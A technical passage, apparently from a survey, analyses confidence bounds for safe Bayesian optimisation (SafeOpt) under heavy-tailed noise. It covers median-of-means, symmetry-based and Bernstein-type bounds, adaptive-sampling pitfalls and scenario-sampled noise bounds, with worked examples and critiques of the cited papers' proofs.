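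Suppose we take nine readings at the setting x from the earlier example, where f(x) = 0.2, and one of them is the 2.36 that was enough to certify an unsafe neighbour as safe.

| Group | Readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.12, 2.36, 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.28, 0.11, 0.18 | 0.19 |

The plain average of all nine readings is 0.43, and the median of means is 0.21. If the wild reading were 2,360 instead, the plain average would be about 262 and the median of means would still be 0.21. A second wild reading in another group would spoil two of the three group averages, and so would spoil the median too.

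### The error bound

Suppose the n readings are independent, with mean f(x) and variance s², and are split into k groups of m = n/k. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that finite variance is enough.

1. A group average has variance s²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses f(x) by more than 2s/√m with probability at most 1/4.
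2. The median can miss by more than 2s/√m only if at least half of the group averages do.
3. The groups are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that half of them miss at no more than e^(−k/8).

With k = ⌈8 ln(1/δ)⌉ groups, the error is therefore at most

s · √(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the plain average, Chebyshev's inequality gives s/√(nδ), and Lugosi and Mendelson note that little better is possible if only the variance is known.

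At δ = 0.01, the plain average has a smaller error bound than median of means, 10s/√n against 12.1s/√n. The bounds are equal near δ = 1/163. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1,000s/√n for the plain average and 21s/√n for median of means. Safe exploration needs probabilities this small, because a total failure probability of 1%, divided evenly over 100 settings and 100 steps, leaves one in a million for each interval. No estimator can guarantee an error below s√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with this variance, so a better method could improve only the constant factor in the median-of-means bound.

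For δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives 37 groups, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 19 are enough. With only three groups, as in the table, the estimate can fail with probability up to 16%, so the example illustrates the method but could not support a safety certificate.

The number of groups depends on δ, so the user must choose δ before computing the estimate. An algorithm that tightens δ from step to step needs more groups later in the run. Adding a constant to every reading shifts the estimate by the same constant, so the position of zero no longer matters as it did for truncation. The estimate can be computed without s, but a safety certificate also needs the width of the interval, which depends on s.

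If the variance is infinite but the central moment M = E[|y − f(x)|^(1+α)] is finite, ⌈8 ln(2/δ)⌉ groups give an error of at most

8 · (12 M^(1/α) ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)).

Again, no estimator can improve on this rate in general. Halving the error takes four times as many readings when α = 1, eight times as many when α = 1/2, and about 2,000 times as many when α = 0.1.

### Repeating measurements during a search

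SafeOpt moves between settings, so it seldom has many readings of one quantity. Bandit algorithms address this by measuring each chosen setting r times, but they differ in where they take the median. According to Xue and colleagues, Medina and Yang took the median of the r readings at each setting and ran one regression on the results. A median of single readings estimates the median of the noise distribution, not its mean, so when the noise is skewed, the readings must first be averaged in groups.

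Shao and colleagues ran r separate regressions, one on the first reading from every setting, another on the second readings, and so on. They measured the distance from each fitted model to all the others and kept the model with the smallest median distance. Xue and colleagues also ran r regressions but took the median of the regressions' predictions separately for each candidate, since a model may be accurate for one candidate and poor for another.

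For a linear problem with K candidates and T trials in all, the algorithm repeats each measurement r = ⌈8 ln(2KT ln T/δ)⌉ times. With 20 candidates, 10,000 trials and δ = 0.01, this is 158 repeats, which leaves the algorithm 63 decisions. In return, the confidence multiplier is small, and it grows with the same power of t as the multiplier for truncated weighted readings.

The argument carries over to kernels when the settings are fixed in advance. In each regression the noise contributes Σ w_i ε_i to the prediction at x, with variance s² Σ w_i². The bound on the noise-free error given earlier implies Σ w_i² ≤ σ_t²(x)/λ. By Chebyshev's inequality, each prediction's noise then stays within 2sσ_t(x)/√λ with probability at least 3/4, and the median of r predictions is valid with

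β = B + 2s/√λ,

except with probability e^(−r/8). For the Student's t noise of the running example, s² = 0.03 and β is about 4.5, where truncating raw readings gave 114. The price is in the repeats. To cover 100 settings over 30 rounds with a total failure probability of 1%, r has to be 101, or about 70 by the exact binomial calculation.

On a finite grid, going from 100 to 10,000 settings takes only 37 more repeats. In *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) prove a bound that can cover infinitely many functions at once with only a finite moment of order 1+α. Their theorem requires independent draws from one distribution and, with its stated constants, at least 7,000 groups.

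An adaptive search chooses its settings as it goes, so the weights can depend on earlier noise even when each measurement is repeated. Xue and colleagues deal with this by sorting rounds into stages. A round joins the data of stage j when the interval at the chosen candidate is wider than 2^(−j). That width depends on which settings the algorithm has measured, not on the readings, and the remaining choices use readings only from earlier stages. The readings within a stage are therefore independent, given the settings.

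Safe exploration can avoid this problem more simply by taking repeated measurements at a certified setting x. A fresh batch of repeats can be independent given the choice of x, however the algorithm made that choice. The median of means of the batch then lies within 2s/√m of f(x) with the stated probability, and SafeOpt's drop rule can use this interval directly, without any regression. Over 30 rounds with a total failure probability of 1%, each batch needs 65 groups. With the noise above, one reading per group gives a half-width of 0.35, and four per group give 0.17. These options take 1,950 and 7,800 trials in all, whereas the quadrotor made 30 flights. Conditions must also stay the same during a batch, because a motor that warms up, for example, would make the errors dependent.

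A median of means shouldn't be used as an ordinary reading in the sub-Gaussian formula. Under skewed noise, its average error is generally not zero, so the errors may not cancel over many batches. It is best to treat each error as bounded but otherwise arbitrary.

### Elimination in phases

Tajdini and colleagues avoid repeats altogether. Phase ℓ of their elimination algorithm aims at an accuracy of 2^(−ℓ):

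1. Choose a probability distribution over the remaining candidates that keeps the moment of order 1+α of the estimates small, even for the candidate that is hardest to estimate.
2. Draw settings independently from this distribution and take one reading at each.
3. For each candidate a, multiply every reading by a weight that depends on a and on the setting measured. Each product is then a crude estimate of f(a), apart from a small regularisation bias. Take a robust mean of the products.
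4. Fit one function whose largest disagreement with these robust means is as small as possible, and drop every candidate whose fitted value is more than 4 · 2^(−ℓ) below the best.

The products for a given candidate are independent, so the robust mean can group products from different settings. Tajdini and colleagues note that median of means would work just as well as the truncated mean used in their proofs. Because the settings are random, the products vary even without noise, so the bound requires a limit on |f| as well as on the noise moment.

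The weights depend only on inner products between features, which a kernel supplies, so the method extends to functions in an RKHS. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν in d dimensions, their sublinear regret bound is of order

T^(1 − (α/(1+α)) · 2ν/(2ν+d))

up to logarithms. At α = 1 this matches the best possible rate. For ν = 5/2, d = 2 and α = 1/2 the exponent is 0.76, and the known lower limit is 0.74.

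The paper's only experiment is small and linear, with 100,000 trials, centred Pareto noise with infinite variance, and ten repetitions. From 40 dimensions upwards, the method's average regret was similar to or lower than that of an earlier truncation algorithm, and its advantage grew with the dimension. The experiment used the truncated mean, so it provides no evidence about median of means.

A safe version would have to draw each phase only from the current safe set and add settings between phases, whereas elimination only removes them. Working in phases is compatible with safety because, if the algorithm certifies the set before a phase begins, every trial in that phase is certified in advance.

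SafeOpt could use the same technique with the median of predictions. If it freezes its safe set during a phase and always measures the setting with the largest σ_t, it can choose all the phase's settings without using that phase's readings, because σ_t(x) does not depend on the readings. If it also measures each setting r times and fits the regression to that phase's data alone, the multiplier B + 2s/√λ is valid when the phase ends.

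But the safe set cannot grow during a phase, however clear the early readings are, and a setting admitted by mistake may be tried many times before the next review. The phases in the paper are also very long. With noise variance 0.03, 100 candidates, a million trials and a function of a single feature, the first phase takes about 160,000 readings to reach an accuracy of 1/2.

Medina and Yang, Shao and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Tajdini and colleagues all judge their algorithms by regret and impose no safety limit. The safe variants described here follow from their error bounds, but they do not state or test these variants in their papers.

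### Symmetry in place of a moment bound

Some noise distributions have no mean. The standard example is Cauchy noise (Student's t with one degree of freedom), where averaging a group doesn't help because the average of Cauchy errors is as spread out as a single error. In *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) reverse the order used in median of means, taking the median within each group and then the mean of the medians. They assume that the noise is symmetric about zero and that, for some q > 0, an error larger than y has probability at most y^(−q). The target f(x) is then the centre of symmetry of the measurements at x.

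The median of a group of m readings misses f(x) by more than 4^(1/q) with probability at most 2e^(−m/8). For Cauchy noise in these units, that threshold is 4. Because the noise is symmetric, the medians' errors average to zero and cancel in the final mean, whose error shrinks at a rate that can come close to 1/√n. This is faster than the limit stated above for infinite variance because the worst cases behind that limit are skewed, with rare large readings of one sign.

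Zhong and colleagues use this estimate to filter readings before passing them to any algorithm designed for sub-Gaussian noise. SafeOpt could in principle use the same filter, since all the repeats take place at one chosen setting. However, the theorem requires a daunting number of repeats, roughly 54,000 per decision for 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.01, Cauchy noise and groups of about √n readings.

The experiments used 20 candidates in 10 dimensions and Student's t noise with 3, 1.02, 1 and 0.5 degrees of freedom. With 1.02 degrees of freedom, all six earlier algorithms performed poorly, and adding the filter greatly improved two of them. All the noise was symmetric.

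Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, use symmetry to remove the need for a known moment. To test a proposed centre θ, they subtract θ from every reading, then repeatedly flip the signs of the differences at random and compute the median of means each time. If θ is the true centre, flipping signs does not change the distribution, so the median of means of the unflipped differences is equally likely to take any rank among the flipped ones. The upper bound is the largest θ that the test does not reject. Its coverage is exact for any number of independent readings, and the user does not have to supply α or M. Applying the method to the negated readings gives the lower bound needed for safety.

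Ten readings have only 1,024 sign patterns, so they cannot give a useful bound at a failure probability far below 1 in 1,000. About 20 readings can be enough for a failure probability of one in a million, for which median of means needed 111 groups by Hoeffding's inequality. In simulations with two options and symmetrised Pareto noise of infinite variance, the method had the lowest average regret of those compared, including versions of truncation and median of means that were given the exact moment.

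The saving depends entirely on symmetry, because high readings provide information about low readings that have not yet occurred only if an error of −30 is exactly as likely as one of +30. In the earlier example, readings are 0.4 with probability 0.99 and −29.6 with probability 0.01, so f(x) = 0.1. The median of 21 such readings is 0.4 except with probability below 10⁻¹⁶, so the mean of medians settles on 0.4, and its confidence interval narrows around that wrong value as readings accumulate. Zhong and colleagues remark, without proof, that a zero mean can replace symmetry when q > 1. This noise is a counterexample, because it has mean zero and satisfies their tail condition with q of about 1.36.

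The resampled bound does no better. When all 50 readings in a batch are 0.4, which happens 61% of the time, flipping signs shows almost no support for any centre below 0.4, so a lower bound with a nominal 1% failure probability is 0.4. This bound is wrong in at least 60% of batches, and SafeOpt's drop rule could then admit the unsafe neighbour from the earlier example. Ordinary median of means also returns 0.4 for such a batch, but its interval uses the true standard deviation of about 3. With seven groups of seven readings, its lower bound is near −1.9, which is correct but too low to help expand the safe set.

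Skewed noise is common in practice. Network delays have a minimum and a long upper tail. A controller's score may be skewed even when the physical disturbance is symmetric. If the score penalises squared position error, starting too far to the left or right lowers it. The long tail is then on the low-performance side, which is the dangerous side for a safety certificate.

When a moment bound is available, symmetry is unnecessary, and recent intervals are much tighter than those from median of means. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) gives intervals that require a known bound on some central moment of order above two. Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom has such moments, of orders below three. For independent readings from one distribution, the interval's coverage holds at every sample size, and its width approaches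 that of the usual normal interval as n grows. The paper also gives a version that is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, so an experimenter could stop repeating a measurement as soon as the lower bound is high enough, whereas with median of means the number of repeats must be fixed beforehand.

The readings may depend on one another as long as each has the same mean given the past. Repeated readings at one certified setting can meet this condition, but readings taken at different settings for a regression do not. As with truncation, the user must supply the moment bound from outside knowledge.

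## Error bounds fitted to each class of noise

Truncation alters the readings, and median of means needs many repeats of each one. Teutsch and colleagues avoid both. They keep the ordinary estimate μ_t(x) = Σ w_i y_i and change only the bound on its noise part. Splitting the error as before gives

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ B · √(σ_t²(x) − λ‖w‖²) + |Σ w_i ε_i|,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Where the usual proof reduces the noise to the single number N_t, Teutsch and colleagues leave the weighted sum intact and apply whichever concentration inequality suits the noise.

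### Four bounds at one setting

When x and the measured settings are fixed, the weights are constants. We assume that the errors are independent with mean zero, and write w_max for the largest absolute weight and s for the standard deviation of the noise.

For sub-Gaussian noise, independence turns the exponential average of the sum into a product, so for every number θ

E[ exp(θ Σ w_i ε_i) ] ≤ exp(θ² R² ‖w‖²/2).

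The sum is therefore sub-Gaussian too, with scale R‖w‖. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds c by exp(θ²R²‖w‖²/2 − θc). Setting θ = c/(R²‖w‖²) minimizes this bound, giving exp(−c²/(2R²‖w‖²)). Allowing for both signs and solving for c gives the Hoeffding-type bound in the first row of the table below.

Zero-mean noise with bound E satisfies the same inequality with R = E, but this is wasteful if most errors are much smaller than E. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well:

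P( |Σ w_i ε_i| > c ) ≤ 2 exp( −c² / (2s²‖w‖² + ⅔ E w_max c) ).

Solving for c gives two terms. One is the term that sub-Gaussian noise with scale s would give, and the other accounts for the largest error any single reading could contribute. Teutsch and colleagues use the smaller of the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds.

Sub-exponential noise satisfies E[exp(θε)] ≤ exp(θ²κ²/2) only for |θ| < 1/τ, where κ and τ are known constants. In the weighted sum, θ must therefore stay below 1/(τ w_max). For moderate c, the best θ lies inside this range, and the tail bound is Gaussian with κ in place of R. For larger c, θ is set to its limit, and the probability bound falls only as exp(−c/(2τ w_max)). The larger of the two resulting bounds is valid in both cases.

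If only the variance is known, the sum has variance s²‖w‖² and Chebyshev's inequality gives s‖w‖/√δ.

The last column of the table shows each bound after 100 readings at the same setting, with s = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million. Each weight is then about 0.01 and ‖w‖ is about 0.1.

| Noise | Bound on the noise part | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, R = 0.1 | R‖w‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) | 0.054 |
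| Bounded, E = 0.5 | s‖w‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) + ⅔ E w_max ln(2/δ) | 0.10 |
| Centred chi-squared, κ = 0.14, τ = 0.28 | the larger of κ‖w‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) and 2τ w_max ln(2/δ) | 0.08 |
| Finite variance | s‖w‖/√δ | 10 |

For the bounded noise, the Hoeffding version would give 0.27.

### From one setting to all of them

Dividing the earlier per-step failure probability equally among the Z settings is enough to cover them all at every step. Each interval at step t then has a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²Z).

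The first three bounds change little as the number of settings Z grows, because δ appears in them only inside a logarithm. At t = 100 and δ = 0.01, going from 100 settings to 10,000 raises the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) from 6.3 to 7.0. The Chebyshev factor 1/√δ rises from about 13,000 to 130,000, because it is proportional to √Z. It also grows in proportion to t, while ‖w‖ at a repeatedly measured setting shrinks only as 1/√t. The Chebyshev interval therefore widens as readings accumulate, unless the user fixes the length of the run in advance and divides δ equally among the steps.

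A finite list of settings needs no further steps. For a continuous range, Teutsch and colleagues use a grid with every setting within a distance ζ of a grid point, and then bound how much the noise sum can change over that distance. They assume that moving one argument of the kernel by a distance r changes its value by at most L·r^p, with p at most 1. This leads to two corrections, because the norm ‖w‖ can differ from its value at the nearest grid point by up to √(L/(2λ))·ζ^(p/2), and the noise sum can change by up to Lζ^p times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of (K_t + λI)⁻¹ε.

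A finer grid shrinks both corrections but needs more points, roughly ζ^(−d) in d dimensions. For the first three noise classes, halving ζ adds only about 0.7d to the logarithm. For the Chebyshev bound, √Z grows as ζ^(−d/2). With p = 1, this growth cancels the reduction in the first correction in one dimension and outweighs it in higher dimensions, so no grid makes that term small.

An error in the proof affects the second correction. The proof bounds the length of the columns of (K_t + λI)⁻¹ by 1, but the general bound is 1/λ, so with λ = 0.01 the correction may be 100 times larger than stated. When p = 1, a grid 100 times finer fixes this and adds only 4.6 per dimension to the logarithmic term in the light-tailed bounds.

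The new bounds help most away from the data, where σ_t is large because f is unexplored. The standard formula multiplies all of σ_t by a factor that also covers noise, while the new noise term is small there because the weights are small. In the example with one reading at x and an unsafe neighbour x′, the half-width at x′ falls from 2.10 to 0.84 under sub-Gaussian noise, even after allowing for 100 settings.

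Teutsch and colleagues compared their intervals with the standard ones in 100 simulated runs of 1,000 random measurements each, with bounded noise and up to three input dimensions. Their intervals covered a smaller area in every scenario. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because the standard formula as they print it counts the log-determinant twice, which can widen its noise part by up to a factor of √2. Although the standard deviation was a fifth of the noise bound, the Bernstein version beat the Hoeffding version only in one dimension with many measurements, where no single measurement carries much weight.

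They also allow correlated sub-Gaussian errors, replacing R‖w‖ with √(wᵀCw) for a known matrix C that limits the errors' joint spread. If every pair of errors has correlation 0.2, for example, the average of 100 readings has a scale of 0.46R, compared with 0.1R with independent errors, and further readings barely reduce it.

### Truncated readings

Because the Chebyshev version grows so fast, Teutsch and colleagues also offer a bound for the truncated readings of Chowdhury and Gopalan. The truncation level b_t is the same. They apply the Hoeffding-type bound to the random remainder, with 2b_t in place of R, and add at most √(1+α)·b_t‖w‖ for the bias. On a finite list of settings, the noise part is therefore at most

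( 2√(2 ln(2/δ′)) + √(1+α) ) · b_t ‖w‖, with δ′ = 6δ/(π²t²Z).

For the Student's t noise of the running example, this gives a half-width of about 10 at the unsafe neighbour after one reading, compared with about 20 for the Chebyshev version and about 50 for the original truncation interval. All three are too wide to certify a setting when the function stays between −1 and 1.

### A test in safe control

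Teutsch and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated system with a single state x. If the controller applies an input u, the next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x) is unknown. The input must lie between −2.05 and 2.05, and the next state must be at least 0.05x. The controller replaces f(x) by its lower bound, so it can certify some input only if the half-width of the interval is at most

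1.05 + 0.45x + μ_t(x).

With an accurate estimate, this allowance never exceeds about 2.1 for states between −2 and 2.

The noise was chi-squared, generated by squaring a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1 and subtracting the mean of the square. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of only 0.014. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which the controller could certify an input.

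| Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | Above zero throughout, 71.6% after 1,000 measurements |
| New truncation bound | Zero after 50 measurements |
| Chebyshev on a grid | Zero throughout |
| 2019 truncation bound | Zero throughout |

The test counted only whether a certified input existed. A rate of zero therefore means that the controller could not certify any input, not that it took unsafe actions, and a high rate does not show that the certified inputs were safe.

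These failures are weak evidence about heavy tails because the noise was so small. Teutsch and colleagues assumed |f| < 2 to get a moment bound on the readings, and this set the truncation level at 2.01·t^(1/4). A reading that large would require a noise value about 70 standard deviations above its mean, so truncation removed nothing in practice. The error bound still allows for errors of twice that level. With a small λ, one measurement adds roughly 20 to the half-width at the measured state, ten times what the controller can tolerate. Each measurement therefore made the states around it impossible to certify, and eventually no state could be certified.

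The choice of norm bound makes the 71.6% success rate hard to interpret. Teutsch and colleagues set B = 1, so before any measurement the interval for f is −1 to 1 everywhere. That interval alone certifies an input at every state above −0.11, or 53% of the test states, and the 1,000 measurements raise the rate from 53% to 71.6%. B = 1 is also too small for this function, which has peaks and troughs of about 0.98, 0.80 and 0.54 on both sides of zero, at states that are almost unrelated under the chosen kernel. Those values alone require a norm of about 1.9. With a valid B, all the intervals would be wider and the success rates lower, so the ranking of the four bounds is more trustworthy than the percentages.

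### When earlier readings decide the settings

Teutsch and colleagues list safe Bayesian optimisation as a use for their bounds, even though the bounds assume settings fixed in advance. One of their results lets each error depend on earlier errors, but it still doesn't allow the settings to depend on them. A small example shows what goes wrong when the settings depend on past errors.

Suppose each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the estimate at x is the plain average of the readings at x. The algorithm measures x once. If the error is +1, the reading looks good and the algorithm moves on to a setting that gives no information about x. If the error is −1, it measures x again.

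| First error | Second error at x | Error of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | none | +1 | 1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 |

The estimate is too high by 0.25 on average, although each error has mean zero given the past. The first error has weight 1 when it is positive and ½ when it is negative. If there are two equal weights, the first error must have been −1. Hoeffding's inequality therefore no longer applies, because it assumes that the first error is still random once the weights are known.

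SafeOpt can behave in much the same way. A high reading at x may admit new settings, which SafeOpt measures next because their intervals are the widest. After a low reading, it has few options other than measuring x again. Overestimates would therefore last longer than underestimates, and they are the more dangerous error.

Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked how wide intervals have to be when settings depend on earlier readings. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, showed that the logarithmic growth available for fixed settings is not enough in general. They combine a linear kernel in one coordinate with a periodic kernel in another, and build a sampling rule that uses past errors to choose the first coordinate. At a setting named before the run begins, and with normal noise, the estimate is wrong by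 at least a constant times

( B + R√(γ_t/λ) ) · σ_t(x)

with probability at least 6/11, once t is large enough. For this kernel γ_t grows as a power of t. A multiplier that grows only logarithmically therefore fails in more than half of all sufficiently long runs.

Hu and Simchi-Levi's sampling rule is contrived, since it uses knowledge of f to recover the errors from the readings. Their proof does not show that SafeOpt samples this way, and they leave open whether a squared exponential or Matérn kernel alone allows the same effect. But a safety guarantee needs a proof that its interval holds, and the bounds for fixed settings do not provide that proof for SafeOpt.

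The proof holds again if the rule for choosing settings does not depend on the readings. One such rule, used in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021), is to always measure where σ_t is largest. The paper derives the fixed-settings intervals given earlier for sub-Gaussian and light-tailed noise and uses them to analyse this rule. In safe exploration the readings also determine the safe set, so the rule has to be combined with the phases described earlier, each with a frozen safe set and its own fit. All four bounds then hold for each phase if its errors are independent of those in earlier phases.

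### Martingale bounds beyond sub-Gaussian noise

The standard sub-Gaussian interval avoids the problem without phases. Its proof uses the running total Σ ε_i k(·, x_i), where each setting x_i is chosen before its error ε_i arises and no later step reweights that term. In the coin example, the errors at x total +1 half the time and average −1 otherwise, so the mean total is zero. N_t measures the size of the running total relative to the amount of data collected, and the bound on N_t does not involve the weights w_i.

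Bounds of this kind are called self-normalised, and several recent ones replace the sub-Gaussian condition with a Bernstein-type one. *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound whose width depends on the information gain rather than the number of features, which is infinite for most kernels. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives another for bounded noise whose variance may change with the setting.

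The version by Janz (2026), in *Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales*, converts easily into an interval for SafeOpt. It concerns any running total of random elements, each with mean zero given the past and length at most 1. If k(x,x) ≤ 1 and the noise has bound E, then ε_i k(·, x_i)/E is such an element. Suppose that the noise variance given the past is at most s². Matching Janz's regularisation to λ then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ at every step,

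N_t ≤ s√L_t + E·L_t/(6√λ), where L_t = ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ.

Dividing by √λ and adding B gives a confidence multiplier that holds for all settings at once, however the algorithm chooses them, and doesn't require a grid.

The second term is large when λ is small. Take E = 0.5, s = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, with 1,000 readings at one setting. With λ = 0.01, the noise part of the half-width at that setting is 0.56 under the Bernstein formula and 0.07 under the sub-Gaussian formula with R = 0.5. With λ = 4, the values are 0.03 and 0.06. But a large λ also smooths more, so with few readings the estimate stays close to zero and the interval stays wide. The Bernstein interval suits long runs with rare large errors and would not have helped in 30 quadrotor flights.

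Sub-exponential noise is harder to handle. Janz gives an example where the noise satisfies the relevant exponential inequalities but the supermartingale argument fails, so this construction needs bounded errors. The sub-exponential inequalities in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* use a different argument. One version for bounded noise also estimates the variance from the data, provided the variance is the same at every setting. These bounds may include an extra logarithmic term, and the sub-Gaussian bound is tighter unless the variance is well below the maximum the noise bound allows.

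For noise with only a finite variance, a short argument gives a usable bound without exponential averages. Suppose that each error has mean zero and variance at most s² given the past. Since the algorithm chooses x_t before ε_t arises, the average increase in N_t² at step t is at most s² times the increase in ln det(I + K_t/λ). Over T steps that logarithm can reach at most 2γ_T. Hence N_t² + s²(2γ_T − ln det(I + K_t/λ)) is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 2s²γ_T, and Ville's inequality gives

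N_t ≤ s√(2γ_T/δ) for all t up to T,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The multiplier is β = B + s√(2γ_T/(λδ)). It holds at all settings at once, does not require truncation, and needs no moment bound on f.

For the Student's t noise of the running example, with δ = 0.01 and a kernel for which 2γ_T is 40, β is about 111. This is close to the 2019 truncation method's starting value of 114, but β stays constant during the run. Reducing the half-width to 0.2 at one setting takes about 3,100 readings instead of 50 million. The drawback is that the noise part of the multiplier scales with 1/√δ, so lowering the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% makes that part ten times larger.

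## Safe exploration with noise bounds sampled from a noise model

The multiplier of 111 is so large because it has to cover every noise distribution with the same variance. An experimenter who can simulate the noise can instead fit the bound to one distribution. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann propose a version of SafeOpt that does this, designed for noise that is heavy-tailed, larger at some settings than at others, or both.

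### From simulated draws to a multiplier

After each measurement, the algorithm draws m_t simulated errors from the noise distribution at the setting x_t and uses their largest absolute value, E_t, as its bound on the real error. The user chooses a tolerated exceedance p, the highest acceptable probability that the real error is larger than E_t. Because the draws are random, E_t can be too small to meet this tolerance. The user limits the chance of this with a confidence parameter q.

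To find how many draws are enough, let c be the level that the real error exceeds with probability p. The bound E_t is too small only if all m_t draws fall below c, and this happens with probability (1−p)^(m_t). The algorithm therefore needs

(1−p)^(m_t) ≤ q_t, where q_t = 6q/(π²t²).

The q_t sum to q over an unlimited run. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, q_1 is about 0.00061 and ln(1/q_1)/ln(1/0.9) is 70.3, so the first step takes 71 draws. Step 200 takes 171. Making q a thousand times smaller would add only 66 draws per step, but making p ten times smaller would multiply the total per step by about ten.

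This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which replaces an endless list of uncertain constraints with a random sample of them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, consider convex problems with d variables and m sampled constraints. They prove that the solution violates more than a fraction p of all possible constraints with probability at most

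Σ C(m,i) pⁱ (1−p)^(m−i), summed over i = 0, …, d−1,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Here the only variable is the noise bound, so d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1−p)^m. Bounding the noise of two functions jointly makes d = 2 and raises the first step's 71 draws to 94.

The sampled bounds then replace the sub-Gaussian limit on N_t. Let ρ_t be the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹, which is always below 1. Whatever the errors are, N_t² is at most ρ_t times the sum of their squares. If the sum of squared errors stays below the sum of squared bounds, a valid multiplier is

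β_t = B + √(ρ_t/λ) · √(E_1² + … + E_t²).

The second square root is the Euclidean norm of all the bounds so far. This step uses only the size of the errors, so they need not have mean zero. It also holds however the algorithm chose its settings, so it avoids the problem that adaptive choices cause for the bounds of Teutsch and colleagues. But the multiplier does not account for errors cancelling, and it grows roughly as √t when the bounds are similar in size. Tokmak and colleagues do not establish when the algorithm must finish exploring.

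The running example has Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 0.1, for which the median of E_1 is 0.59. The multiplier after one reading is then about 6.9, close to the 4.7 from the sub-Gaussian formula and far below the 111 for finite variance. The drop rule now admits the unsafe neighbour only if the reading is at least 0.94 too high, up from 0.73. The chance of such an error falls from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 790.

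### The premises of the safety theorem

*Bayesian optimization and scenario programming for safe control parameter tuning* (Tokmak, 2026) states the theorem for the whole run. The algorithm tries no unsafe setting and finds the best setting it can safely reach, with confidence 1 − q over the simulated draws and probability 1 − p over the real noise.

Like SafeOpt, the method assumes a starting safe set and a valid norm bound B for every safety function. In their experiments, Tokmak and colleagues scaled the synthetic functions to have norm exactly 1 and gave the algorithm that value. Simulating the noise more accurately does not correct a B that is too small.

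This approach assumes that the computer can draw independent errors from the same distribution as the real noise at the chosen setting. A complete model of the noise therefore replaces the sub-Gaussian scale R or the moment bound v. The simulator must reproduce the tails of the real noise, although the user does not need a formula for them. Suppose the simulator draws normal errors with standard deviation 0.1, while the real errors follow the Student's t distribution above. About 8% of the real errors then exceed the median first bound, compared with 1% under the model. The algorithm cannot detect this mismatch by drawing more simulated values, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

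Recorded errors could replace the simulator, but the experimenter rarely sees the errors alone, because each reading also contains the unknown f(x). A run of 200 steps also uses about 30,500 noise draws, which a computer can easily generate but most laboratories could not collect. Tokmak lists building noise samplers from radar data, with industrial partners in Finland, as future work.

### A guarantee for each step and a guarantee for the run

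The proof has a gap. The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − p, nothing goes wrong at any step of the run. With confidence 1 − q, the sampling only ensures that at every step the real error has a probability of at most p of exceeding its bound. Tokmak and colleagues divide q among the steps but use the full p at each one. The 2017 sub-Gaussian bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan does provide a whole-run guarantee.

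The difference is large over 200 steps. If each error exceeds its bound with probability 0.1, independently of the others, an average of 20 errors exceed their bounds. The chance that none does is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion.

The sampled bounds are usually better than this. The first real error and its 71 simulated errors come from the same distribution, so the real one is the largest with probability 1/72, or 1.4%. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this average probability from the general theory. Because the number of draws grows during the run, 200 steps produce on average only about 1.3 errors above their bounds. Even so, roughly three runs in four contain at least one such error, so the claim about the whole run cannot depend on every bound holding.

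The multiplier is valid as long as the sum of squared errors stays below the sum of squared bounds, and most errors are far smaller than their bounds. For Student's t noise with 10 degrees of freedom and scale 1, the average squared error is 1.25, while the square of the first bound is typically about 10. After a few steps, the gap between the two sums is so large that one error has to be several times its own bound to close it. Most of the risk is in the first step, before any gap has built up. Averaged over the simulated draws, that step fails with probability 1.4%, and all later steps together add only a few tenths of a percentage point. Later steps add more risk when the noise has heavier tails, because a single outlier can close a larger gap.

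This argument assumes that the noise has about the same scale throughout the run. If the algorithm moves to noisier and noisier settings, the allowance from the quieter ones helps little. If, in an extreme case, the noise becomes ten times larger at every step, each step is almost a separate comparison of one error with one bound. The inequality then fails within 20 steps with a probability of about 17%, above the stated 10%. After a failure, the proof no longer rules out an unsafe trial, although slack in the rest of the interval may still prevent one. The theorem therefore needs either an extra condition on how the noise scale changes or a smaller p at each step.

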